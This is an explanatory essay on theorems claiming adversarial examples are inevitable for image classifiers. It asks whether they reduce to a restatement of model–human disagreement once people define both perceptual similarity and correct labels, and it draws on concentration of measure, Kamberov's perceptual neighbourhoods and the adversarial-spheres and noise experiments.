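# Do proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable still say anything when people define both similarity and correct labels?

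## What the inevitability theorems say, and what changes when people define similarity

An adversarial example is an input that lies close to an ordinary one but that a classifier labels wrongly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return a category such as "ox". Szegedy and colleagues made the problem famous in 2013 with pairs of pictures that people could hardly tell apart but that neural networks put into different categories. Engineers have since proposed many defences, and attackers have broken most of them, often quickly.

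*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a typical adversarial example. A network correctly labels a photograph of an ox, but labels it "traffic light" after a small change to the pixels. Any person would still call it an ox. The change leaves visible marks in the smooth sky when the attacker can alter every pixel, but the grass hides it when the attacker alters only a small subset.

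People disagree about what such cases mean. Some take them as evidence of concept divergence, the hypothesis that a classifier's category, such as "ox", differs substantially from the human category of the same name. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, leans this way and concludes that humans and networks classify images "in fundamentally different ways". Others think the network need not be peculiar. They argue that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every point can lie close to any set that isn't tiny, so a classifier that gets even a small share of inputs wrong will have a mistake near almost every input.

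This second view rests on theorems that depend on a notion of closeness, usually measured in pixel values. If closeness instead means similarity as people perceive it, and the correct label is the one people give, it is no longer obvious that the theorems add anything to the observation that classifiers and people sometimes disagree.

### Data, distance and labels

The setting has three ingredients. There is a probability distribution μ over inputs, where μ(S) is the chance that an input arriving at random falls in the set S. There is a distance d between inputs. And there is a function h that gives each input x its correct category h(x). For photographs the usual authority on the correct category is people, so h(x) is the category people assign to x, its human label. (Most of the papers write c for this function and keep the letter h for something else.)

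The error set E of a classifier f is the set of inputs x where f(x) differs from the correct label h(x), and μ(E) is the ordinary error rate. The expansion E_ε consists of E and every input within distance ε of it. These are exactly the inputs from which an attacker can reach an error by moving at most ε. The literature calls their share, μ(E_ε), the adversarial risk. The remaining share, 1 − μ(E_ε), is the robustness of f.

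Everything then turns on how fast sets grow when they expand. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, describe this growth with a concentration function of two parameters:

H(α, ε) = inf { μ(S_ε) : μ(S) ≥ α }

H(α, ε) is the smallest probability that the expansion of a set can have if the set has probability at least α. A space has concentration of measure if H(α, ε) is close to 1 for a modest α and a small ε. In such a space, any set that holds 1% of the probability lies near roughly 99% of all points.

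In other spaces, expanding a set of errors adds no probability to it. Suppose μ gives equal probability to each of a hundred photographs, no two of which lie within ε of each other. A set that holds a single photograph has probability 0.01, and expanding it by ε adds no other photograph, so H(0.01, ε) = 0.01.

Suppose all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. A random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Let S be the set of strings with at most 4,884 ones, which make up about 1% of the total. Any string with at most 5,001 ones can be turned into a member of S with at most 117 flips, and about half of all strings have that few ones. With 234 flips, the same is true of any string with at most 5,118 ones, which includes about 99% of all strings. Harper proved in the 1960s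 that sets of this shape expand the least, so no other set containing 1% of the strings expands less, and H(0.01, 234) is about 0.99.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) applied this result to classifiers in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If a classifier errs on 1% of all 10,000-bit strings, then about 99% of the strings are within 234 bit flips of an error, which is 2.3% of the positions. For strings of n bits, the distance is about 2.34√n flips, so at a million bits it is about 0.23% of the positions.

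### Concentration sets the best possible robustness

The link between concentration and robustness is exact, because the best possible robustness among all classifiers with an error rate of at least α is 1 − H(α, ε). Zhang and Evans (2021) state this as a lemma in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* and credit it to Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*.

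To prove the upper bound, let f be a classifier with an error rate of at least α. Its error set E has μ(E) ≥ α, so by the definition of H the expansion of E has probability at least H(α, ε), and the robustness of f is at most 1 − H(α, ε). To show that the bound is tight, take any set S with μ(S) ≥ α and build a classifier that copies h outside S and gives a wrong label everywhere inside S. Its error set is S, so its robustness is 1 − μ(S_ε). We can choose S to make μ(S_ε) arbitrarily close to H(α, ε), which makes the robustness arbitrarily close to 1 − H(α, ε).

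The 2018 paper uses an older concentration function, which only covers sets that hold at least half of the probability, so it needs an extra argument to handle smaller error sets. Suppose f errs on 1% of inputs, and expanding any set with at least half of the probability by b covers more than 99% of inputs. If at most half of the inputs lay within b of an error, the other inputs would hold at least half of the probability, and expanding them by b would cover more than 99% of inputs. That expansion would have to overlap the error set, so some of those other inputs would lie within b of an error, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error, and expanding that set by b again covers more than 99% of inputs.

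The concentration function H depends only on μ and d, not on the labels h. Zhang and Evans treat this as a defect, because relabeling the inputs never changes H, although the labels plainly affect how hard it is to learn a robust classifier. In their example, the data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, with the class boundary halfway between them. The set that expands least is a region on the outer side of one cloud, far from the boundary. The classifier with the best possible robustness for its error rate therefore makes all its errors there, on inputs that the simplest methods would classify correctly, and none at the boundary, where learned classifiers tend to fail. The quantity 1 − H(α, ε) is an upper bound on robustness, and real classifiers may fall far below it.

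Labels enter the theorem only through the error rate α. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, a classifier that matches h on every input has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples in this sense, whatever the space or distance. If a classifier differs from h, but only on inputs that have probability zero under μ, then α is still zero and the theorem gives no bound, so adversarial examples may or may not exist.

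The equivalence leaves open whether photographs behave at all like random bit strings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, therefore presents such results as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

### Two kinds of theorem, and two meanings of "concentrated"

The equivalence above is an error-region theorem. It shows that if the error rate is at least α, most inputs lie near the error set. A second kind, the prediction-change theorem, does not require a minimum error rate. It shows that most inputs of some class lie near a point that the classifier labels differently, whatever the correct labels are, so it applies even to classifiers that never make a mistake on ordinary inputs.

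Shafahi and colleagues prove a theorem of this second kind for points on a sphere in n dimensions. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The other labels together then cover at least half, and in high dimensions the expansion of half a sphere is nearly the whole sphere. What is left over is the region where a point keeps its label under every move of length ε. This safe region covers at most a fraction

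√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. Take n = 3,072, the number of values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and moves of a tenth of the sphere's radius. The fraction is then about 1.3 in ten million.

Shafahi and colleagues turn that fraction of the area into a bound on probability by multiplying it by V, the peak density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. A class that is spread evenly has V = 1 and almost no safe points. If V is ten million, the product exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues get a similar result without densities. They split the labels into two groups, each with a substantial share of the inputs. In a concentrated space, nearly every input is near both groups and therefore near a change of label.

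The two kinds of theorem use different definitions of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues sorted existing definitions into three groups, which compare the classifier's label for the altered input x′ with the classifier's label for the original, f(x), the correct label of the original, h(x), or the correct label of the altered input, h(x′). Only a mismatch with h(x′) guarantees that the classifier has mislabeled x′. All three definitions agree if the classifier labeled x correctly and the alteration is too small to change the correct label.

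Without those two conditions, robustness can differ greatly between the definitions. Suppose the correct rule for a bit string is "yes if the first bit is 1", and a classifier outputs "yes" only if the first twenty bits are all 1. It outputs "no" for almost every string, and changing that output takes ten flips on average, so the classifier looks fairly robust by the prediction-change definition. But it is wrong about nearly half of all strings, and every string is within two flips of one it misclassifies.

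The role of the factor V is easy to misread because papers use "concentrated" in two senses, with opposite implications for robustness. People call a space concentrated when it has concentration of measure, which is bad for robustness. But Shafahi and colleagues also use the word for a class with a very high peak density, and their guarantee lapses in that case. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, call a distribution concentrated if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They prove that a classifier robust to small moves can exist only if at least one class has this property. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, switched to "localized" to avoid the confusion, though "small-volume support" is a plainer name.

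Small-volume support and strong concentration of measure can also occur together. For example, a uniform distribution on a thousand-dimensional sphere inside a million-dimensional space is strongly concentrated, even though the sphere has zero volume in the larger space. Small volume makes the theorems that rely on a bounded density uninformative, but it doesn't by itself make H small.

### When people supply the distance

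In nearly all of this work, d compares two lists of pixel values. Common choices are the largest change to any single pixel and the straight-line distance between the two lists. Mahloujifar and colleagues motivate their 2018 paper with altered images that would still look similar to human eyes. Researchers use small changes in pixel values as an easily defined stand-in for that similarity, not because pixel values matter in themselves.

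Pixel distance fails in both directions as a stand-in for the similarity people see. Borji notes that people can barely see a slight rotation or shift of a picture, while the pixel distance may be large. For example, if a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, slides sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same stripes. But every pixel flips, so the pixel distance is as large as it can be between any two pictures of that size. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see while adding little pixel distance. Pixel distance also treats all pixels alike, whereas a disturbance that people notice in the clear sky of the ox photograph can escape them in the grass.

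The equivalence doesn't depend on pixels, though. The short proof uses d only to decide whether two inputs count as close. It doesn't need the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The older argument by way of half the space does need that rule, and also needs closeness to be mutual. So in the short proof, d can be a human metric, however it is obtained, under which two inputs are close when people perceive them as similar. A stricter version counts two inputs as close only when they are indiscriminable, meaning that a person in a given setting cannot tell them apart. Either way, the best possible robustness is still 1 − H(α, ε), with H calculated for the new distance.

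A set of images that covers almost everything when expanded in pixel distance may barely grow when expanded in perceived distance, or the reverse. This dependence on the metric is one reason Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed".

A deeper difficulty is that a human metric ties d to h, because both come from the same people. Pixel distance is arithmetic on pixel values and doesn't depend on human judgement. But if a person cannot tell two pictures apart, that person has no basis for putting them in different categories. Elsayed and colleagues, whom Borji quotes, ran into this when they made pictures to fool human viewers. They observed that if imperceptibility were part of the definition of an adversarial example, there could be no adversarial examples for humans, since a change in how someone classifies a picture is already a change in what that person perceives.

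Under the strict version of the human metric, the condition that a small change preserves the correct label follows from the definition of "small" and need not be assumed. An adversarial example is then a picture that people cannot distinguish from the original but that the classifier, unlike people, puts in a different category. Under a looser version, where close pictures look similar but not identical, some close pictures can have different labels. How many do depends on how closely people's sense of similarity already follows their categories. For example, someone may find two breeds of dog more alike than a dog and a wolf partly because the first two are both dogs.

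When people define both d and h, the error-region theorem assumes that the classifier disagrees with people on some share α of inputs. If the space is concentrated, it follows that almost every input has another one near it, by people's own standard of nearness, on which the classifier disagrees with people. What does anyone learn from this conclusion that was not already in the assumption?

When people define both similarity and correct labels, the theorem may say very little, because it may be circular and only restate in geometric terms that the model and people disagree. One reply is that a 1% error rate doesn't determine how far those errors are from other images, which is exactly what the theorem measures. Another objection is that people's labels seem to stay the same under small perceived changes, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem's premise that natural images are concentrated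 under a human metric. The dispute depends on whether anyone can measure perceived similarity without relying on human categories, and whether natural images are concentrated under the resulting distance.

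## The case that the result only restates disagreement with people

The charge of circularity is easiest to judge when the error-region theorem is written with human labels and a human metric. The left column below gives each line in its general form, and the right column gives the human version, using round numbers of 1% for the error rate and 99% for H.

| General form | With people supplying h and d |
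|---|---|
| f differs from h on a set E with μ(E) ≥ α | The classifier and people put at least 1% of pictures in different categories |
| Any set with probability at least α has an expansion with probability at least H(α, ε) | Take any collection that holds 1% of pictures, add every picture that looks similar to one of them, and the result holds at least 99% |
| Therefore μ(E_ε) ≥ H(α, ε) | For at least 99% of pictures, there is a similar-looking picture on which the classifier and people disagree |

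A critic will object that the result assumes the classifier disagrees with people somewhere and concludes only that it disagrees with them near most inputs. On this view, the result doesn't explain why a network mistakes an ox for a traffic light. Someone who asks that question already knows that networks make mistakes people don't make.

Because pixel distance doesn't come from people, it made it harder to notice that the result may only restate disagreement with people. When people define both similarity and correct labels, the theorem seems to compare one set of human judgments with another.

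The proof also doesn't use the fact that E contains errors. Mahloujifar and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that the "error" in their theorem can be any undesired event. For example, E could be the set of pictures whose top left pixel is pure black. If those make up 1% of pictures and the middle row holds, then 99% of pictures look similar to one with a black corner. So the theorem can't explain why classifiers make errors, or why people don't make the same ones.

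But the black corners are also evidence against the critic, because a result that applies equally well to them can't just restate disagreement with people. The step from 1% to 99% comes entirely from the middle row, which refers to neither the classifier nor the labels.

### Three complaints that share a name

Calling the theorem "circular" could mean any of three objections, which differ greatly in how much they weaken it. The first is that the premises already contain the conclusion. The second is that someone used the labels to define the distance. The third is that people offer the theorem as an alternative to concept divergence when it already assumes some divergence.

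A result isn't empty just because its premises contain its conclusion, since that is true of every valid proof. Harper's result on bit strings follows from the definition of a bit string, and nobody thinks it is empty. Disagreement with people is also not enough on its own to make adversarial examples inevitable. Suppose a classifier swaps "ox" and "bison", each of which covers 1% of pictures, and otherwise agrees with people. It is wrong on 2% of pictures. If people never put indiscriminable pictures in different categories, then no picture of anything else, such as a teapot, is indiscriminable from a picture of an ox or a bison. Expanding the error set to include every picture indiscriminable from an error therefore adds nothing, and the other 98% of pictures can all be told apart from every error.

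The critic has a better version of this complaint. Since the best possible robustness is exactly 1 − H(α, ε), "no classifier with a 1% error rate can be robust" and "the space is concentrated" state the same fact, so neither explains the other. This doesn't matter much for bit strings, because Harper found which sets expand least. For photographs under a human metric, someone would have to find H by other means, and the middle row of the table is blank until they do.

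Defining the distance by the labels is a more serious problem, and can make the result trivial. In the extreme case, two pictures have distance 0 if people put them in the same category and distance 1 if they don't. Any picture the classifier gets wrong is then at distance 0 from every other picture in its category. If the classifier makes at least one mistake in each category, every picture is close to an error, even if the classifier is wrong on only one picture in a million. "Every input lies near an error" then means only that the classifier makes a mistake in every category.

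Nobody proposes that distance, but milder versions exist. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) splits human labelling into two steps. People extract features from a picture, then apply a simple rule to those features to choose a category. The paper measures distance between the features, and describes it as the difference between two pictures "with regards to its classification purpose". For example, someone reading handwritten digits doesn't need the background pixels to recognise a zero, so an attacker can change them without increasing the distance.

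Suppose a digit classifier is wrong exactly when one corner pixel is bright, which happens in 1% of pictures, and suppose the distance between pictures ignores that pixel. Any picture can then be given a bright corner without moving at all, so every picture lies at distance zero from an error. An adversary can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 100% without any concentration of measure. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that a single feature that the classifier uses and people don't need can be enough to destroy its robustness. This is a reasonable account of adversarial examples, but it relies on concept divergence.

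Their distance isn't wholly circular, because the features it uses come before the final choice of category. They point to research on the brain's visual pathway as evidence that such a stage exists. If someone could measure distances at that stage without asking people for categories, the objection would be much weaker.

The remaining complaint is about using the theorem as a rival to concept divergence. When people define the correct labels, the error rate the theorem starts from is how often the model disagrees with people. If any such disagreement counted as concept divergence, the theorem would assume what it was supposed to replace.

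Concept divergence means a *substantial* difference, though, and 1% may not be substantial. Two human annotators could easily disagree on that many pictures. The theorem requires only a small divergence, but the divergence in real networks could still be large.

How large the disagreement looks also depends on which inputs are counted. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines a network's "perceptual manifold" for a category as all the inputs the network assigns to that category with high confidence, usually above 90%. These inputs come from the set of all possible arrays of pixel values, most of which look nothing like a photograph. The error rate α only counts inputs drawn from μ. A network could match people on 99% of photographs even if most of the arrays it confidently labels "ox" are unrecognizable to people.

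So a small α is not evidence that a network's categories match human ones, and it is a mistake to use the theorem to dismiss concept divergence. The theorem still holds, because it is not about where the first 1% of errors came from.

### A perfect copy of people is perfectly robust

In one setting, accuracy and robustness do become the same thing. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial changes relative to a reference classifier, which for pictures is human vision. A small change to a picture counts as adversarial only if the classifier agreed with people before the change, and the change alters the classifier's label but not people's. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a change exists, so it excludes ordinary errors.

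They then look for the classifier that minimises

ordinary error + λ · adversarial risk,

where λ, which is at least zero, sets how much robustness matters. They prove that if people supply the correct labels, any classifier that minimises this sum also has the lowest possible ordinary error, whatever the value of λ.

A classifier that copies people exactly has the lowest possible error. It also has zero adversarial risk, because the definition only allows changes that don't alter the label people give, and those changes don't alter the copy's label either. No classifier can do better on either term, so one with more ordinary error must have a higher total.

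Suggala and colleagues dispute the common view that classifiers must give up some accuracy to become robust. They blame that view partly on definitions that penalise a classifier for changing its answer when the correct label changes. In some of their examples, altering a few pixels changes what a picture shows, so a good classifier ought to change its answer.

The result is also close to circular, since it's hard to see how a classifier that always agrees with people could fail to be robust by their standards. The result doesn't show where an imperfect classifier's errors lie.

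The argument also assumes that people decide which labels are correct. Suppose a biopsy determines the correct label for a medical scan, while similarity and robustness still depend on what a radiologist sees. Then a small λ favours the biopsy and a large λ favours the radiologist, so there is a real trade-off between them.

### Kamberov's perceptual neighbourhoods

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, extends the link between accuracy and robustness to classifiers that make mistakes. He starts from the strict human metric and takes his definition of "indiscriminable" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person can't then use the knowledge that they are distinct.

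The perceptual neighbourhood of x, N(x), is the set of all inputs indiscriminable from x, including x itself. Kamberov calls the other members of N(x) the Doppelgängers of x, and they are adversarial if the classifier labels them differently from x. In one of his examples, most people can't tell two pictures of a cat apart, but the network MobileNetV2 labels one "Persian" and the other "tabby".

Kamberov says people can easily tell the vast majority of known adversarial examples from the originals, so the strict metric would exclude much of what the literature counts as adversarial. He shows an image of a dog that MobileNetV2 labels "Labrador" before a standard attack and "Weimaraner" after it, and the change to the image is easy to see.

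Perceptual neighbourhoods needn't be small balls in any physical distance either. *Golyadkin's Torment* (Kamberov, 2024), an earlier version of the work, cites evidence that people can see infrared light just above 1,040 nanometres, and that its colour matches light of roughly half that wavelength. The neighbourhood of such a light could then have two pieces, far apart in wavelength.

Kamberov's main assumption is that people give the same label to every input in a perceptual neighbourhood N(x). He also shows that chains of indiscriminable inputs can make such a labelling impossible. The assumption ties the distance to the labels without defining either through the other. It limits where the labels can change but doesn't determine what they are.

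The assumption also removes a difference between definitions. An adversarial Doppelgänger is defined by a change in the classifier's own output, so it falls under Diochnos and colleagues' prediction-change definition. But if people give an input and its Doppelgänger the same label and the classifier gives them different ones, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them, which is then in the error set.

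Kamberov's two main results, Observations 3 and 4, use recall, which is the share of a category's inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose each of ten categories has probability 0.1, and the smallest perceptual neighbourhood has probability 0.001.

Observation 4 covers accurate classifiers. If recall is above 99% in every category, the classifier mislabels less than 1% of each category, so its errors in each category have a total probability below 0.001. Suppose it mislabels an input x. N(x) lies inside x's category and has probability at least 0.001, so the classifier can't have mislabeled all of N(x). N(x) therefore contains an input that the classifier labels correctly and that people can't tell from x.

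In general, the argument works if

(1 − recall) · μ(category) < μ(N(x))

for every x, where "category" is the one people assign to x. Kamberov's own proof stops once it has found a neighbour with a different label, but the same inequality shows that a correctly labelled one exists.

Observation 3 reverses the argument for very inaccurate classifiers. If recall is below 1% in every category, the inputs classified correctly in each category have a total probability below 0.001. They can't fill N(x) for any correctly classified input x, so N(x) must contain a misclassified input that is indiscriminable from x.

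Kamberov uses this to argue that giving up accuracy doesn't always make a classifier more robust. But guessing at random among ten categories would give 10% recall, so in this example Observation 3 only applies to classifiers that do far worse than guessing. For recall between 1% and 99%, neither observation gives a guarantee.

He calls a classifier hypersensitive if every input it gets wrong is an adversarial Doppelgänger. Observation 4 therefore means that sufficiently accurate classifiers are either perfect or hypersensitive. He concludes that the only way to make a hypersensitive classifier more robust is to make it more accurate. Each of its errors has an indiscriminable neighbour with a different label, so removing all the adversarial Doppelgängers means removing all the errors.

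If robustness and accuracy are the same thing, a theorem about the limits of robustness might only be a theorem about error rates, which would seem to support the critic.

### Does the condition ever hold for images?

The argument works only if every perceptual neighbourhood has a reasonable amount of probability, as Kamberov acknowledges. His worked examples are one-dimensional, where this condition can be quite mild.

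Suppose the intensities of sounds are spread evenly between 1 and 4. People can't tell two intensities apart if they differ by less than 10%, except that they always notice when a sound crosses 2. The two categories are "up to 2" and "above 2". The smallest neighbourhood in the lower category runs from 1 to 1.1 and has probability 1/30, which is one tenth of the category's probability of 1/3. The ratio is the same in the upper category, so if recall is above 90% for each category, every error is an adversarial Doppelgänger.

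Suppose that each input has a value on twenty independent scales like this one, and that people can tell two inputs apart whenever they can tell them apart on at least one scale. The smallest neighbourhood then has probability (1/30)²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Photographs surely vary in more than twenty ways that people can notice.

If the smallest neighbourhood has probability 10⁻³⁰ and each category has probability 0.1, recall must be above 1 − 10⁻²⁹, which means fewer than one mistake in every 10²⁹ pictures of a category. No one could check this, since a million test pictures wouldn't be enough to distinguish such a classifier from one that makes a mistake every ten billion pictures.

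A rough estimate for real photographs supports the same conclusion. Suppose ten billion independently taken photographs contained no indiscriminable pair. They would form about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so the average probability of a neighbourhood would probably be below 10⁻¹⁹. The condition depends on the *smallest* neighbourhood, which can be far less probable than the average. If the inputs include pixel arrays that don't resemble any photograph, some neighbourhoods may have zero probability, and then no imperfect classifier can satisfy the condition.

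Treating a finite test set as the whole distribution doesn't help. If the set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten categories, and no indiscriminable pairs, every neighbourhood contains a single picture. The required recall is above 99.9%, which means fewer than one mistake per category, so the classifier can't make any errors. The claim that all its errors have correct neighbours is then true only because there are no errors.

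So Observation 4 probably never applies to realistic images. Image classifiers may still be hypersensitive, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. A network's errors could all have indiscriminable neighbours that it labels correctly, as the pair of cat pictures suggests some do, but high accuracy alone doesn't prove that they all do. Kamberov allows for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when some neighbourhoods have negligible probability, which seems to be the normal case for photographs.

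High dimension therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of result. It strengthens the error-region theorem by making bit strings and spheres so concentrated, but it also shrinks perceptual neighbourhoods until Observation 4 has nothing to apply to.

### Near a correct input, or near an error?

Even where Observation 4 applies, its conclusion is much weaker than that of the error-region theorem. Observation 4 implies that every error lies near a correctly classified input, while the error-region theorem implies that most inputs lie near an error. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases errors and correct inputs are close together.

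Suppose each of the ten categories from earlier consists of 100 separate perceptual neighbourhoods with probability 0.001 each, and two classifiers both get 0.5% of every category wrong.

The first classifier spreads its errors evenly, so it mislabels 0.5% of every neighbourhood. As a result, 100% of inputs have a neighbour that people can't tell apart from them but that the classifier gets wrong.

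The second mislabels half of one neighbourhood in each category and nothing else. Only the pictures in those ten neighbourhoods, 1% of all pictures, lie beside an error.

The two classifiers are equally accurate, and both are hypersensitive, since every error has correctly labelled pictures in its neighbourhood. But an attacker can fool the first on any picture and the second on hardly any. So Kamberov's claim that robustness can only improve through accuracy is true if robustness means having no adversarial Doppelgängers. It's false if robustness means the share of inputs with no error in their neighbourhood, because moving the errors can raise that share from 0% to 99% without fixing any of them. Kamberov's paper itself notes that even highly accurate classifiers can be open to an attack that succeeds on every input.

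*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) defines boundary risk as adversarial risk minus the ordinary error rate. This is the probability that a classifier gets an input right but gets another one very close to it wrong. Boundary risk is 99.5% for the scattered errors and 0.5% for the packed ones.

The charge of circularity is strong against Observation 4. The observation's conclusion adds very little to the fact that an accurate classifier disagrees with people at x. It adds only that x has a correctly labelled neighbour, which follows at once from the assumption that the classifier makes too few errors to fill the neighbourhood. Since people give the whole neighbourhood the same label, this means only that the classifier agrees with them about some pictures that look like x.

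The objection is weaker against the claim that most inputs lie near an error. The two classifiers have the same error rate and are judged against the same human labels, yet the claim is true of only one of them. The claim therefore depends on where the classifier disagrees with people, not only on how often.

Concentration makes this true of every classifier, not just one. In the example with separate neighbourhoods, a classifier can confine its errors to a region away from most inputs, which is impossible in a concentrated space.

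Ordinary testing can easily miss this. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes classifiers that label ordinary data correctly and almost never fail under large amounts of random noise. Yet a much smaller, deliberate change can fool them on almost any input. The paper attributes this contrast to concentration of measure.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on exactly the 1% of 10,000-bit strings that have at most 4,884 ones. If a string has exactly 5,000 ones, an attacker can cause an error by changing 116 of them to zeros. By contrast, even 1,000 random flips would cause an error less than once in 10,000 tries, because about as many zeros become ones as the reverse. Someone who knew the error rate and had tested the classifier with plenty of random noise could still not know that almost every string is close to one the classifier gets wrong.

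The critic can still reply that none of this is established for photographs until someone finds a value of H under a distance defined without using the labels.

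## The case that the result shows how far a small error spreads

If lakes cover 1% of a country, a typical house may be close to water or far from it, depending on whether the country has thousands of scattered ponds or one big lake in a corner. Likewise, an error rate doesn't show how far a typical input is from the nearest error.

A defender of the error-region theorem can answer the charge of circularity by saying that the theorem supplies this missing distance. H converts the share of inputs that are errors into the share that lie near an error, and it could have been different. If 1% of inputs are errors, 1% lie near an error when the inputs are a hundred isolated photographs, and 99% do when they are strings of 10,000 bits. The error rate, the labels and the classifier aren't enough to work out which figure applies.

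### Two concentric spheres

The best-known test of this idea uses an invented problem simple enough for researchers to calculate everything. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to name which one. The correct label depends only on the point's distance from the centre, so a one-line rule can classify every point correctly.

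They worked in 500 dimensions and trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. Then they tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes.

Next they searched for mistakes with an attack that started from a random point and moved it in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. After every step, the attack put the point back on its own sphere. The altered point was therefore still a legitimate input with the same correct label, and any change in the network's answer was a real error. On the inner sphere, the mean distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

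The attack may have missed nearer errors, so the true distance could be smaller. The effect also faded in lower dimensions. With 100 dimensions the mean distance settled at about 0.7, and with fewer than 100 the attack eventually found no errors, though this doesn't prove there were none.

A simpler network in the same study shows how such high accuracy can coexist with errors so close by. After rotating the input, this network squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight, and adds up the results. It classifies the point as "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if all the weights lie between about 0.59 and 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the 500 weights. For a random point, no few directions dominate this average, so the total is near the plain average of the weights.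 If that plain average is about 0.8, the network classifies almost every random point correctly, even if many individual weights fall outside the correct range. An attacker can push a point on the inner sphere towards the directions whose weights are above 1 until the total exceeds 1 and the network misclassifies it.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights ended up outside the permitted range. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, far too low for any random test to detect, yet it had adversarial examples. With 50 million points, all 500 weights ended up within the range and the adversarial examples disappeared. That fits the theorem, which does not imply that adversarial examples exist when the error rate is zero.

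### Why a cap is the safest place for errors

The study's main theorem concerns the inner sphere. If a model misclassifies a share α of it, where α is at most one half, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n.

Here n is the number of dimensions, and a normally distributed quantity has probability α of being more than Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations above its mean. For α = 1%, Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is 2.33.

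The proof uses the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from typical points. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman showed in 1977 that this arrangement is a cap, the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut. On Earth, a cap centred on the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole, and its edge is almost 9,000 kilometres from the equator.

In 500 dimensions a cap gives much less protection. For any choice of pole, the heights of random points above the equator roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.045, so almost all of the surface is close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the surface starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A point on the equator is then about 0.10 from an error, and 99% of all points are within about 0.21 of one. Any other arrangement of the same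 amount of error makes the average distance from a point to the nearest error smaller.

This is a maximum, and trained networks could have errors much nearer. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, four for each combination of three architectures and five training set sizes. Whenever a network made enough errors for them to estimate its error rate, the measured distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum for that rate. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as the simple one that squares its inputs. This agreement is a separate finding about networks, since the theorem doesn't require it. On this problem, the error rate alone is enough to predict the distance to the nearest error fairly well.

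Robustness also grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises Φ⁻¹(1 − α) from 2.33 to 4.75, so errors that are ten thousand times rarer are only about twice as far away.

### Errors in visible noise

The spheres result used neither photographs nor a human measure of similarity. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) moved closer to real pictures by adding random noise to every pixel value of a photograph. They assumed that the noisy copy keeps its correct label, which is reasonable as long as people can still see what it shows.

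Suppose a classifier's boundary near the photograph is flat, the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it, and that part also has a standard deviation of 0.1. For 1% of copies to cross, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.23, from the original photograph. The total noise is much larger because it is spread over every dimension. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original. A 1% failure rate at distance 5.54 thus implies an error at distance 0.23, about 24 times closer.

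The noise changes each brightness value by about 25 steps out of 255, which anyone can see. The nearest error needs a change of only about one step per value if the change is spread evenly. The result therefore assumes that the classifier fails on some visibly grainy pictures that people can label correctly, and concludes that it fails on a picture people would struggle to tell from the original, which is hard to describe as a restatement of the premise.

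Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on networks trained on two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test pictures, the nearest error they could find was roughly where a flat boundary would have put it. In one case, an ImageNet network mislabelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest "poodle" 0.246 away, and the attack found one at 0.189. (It also found a different wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024.)

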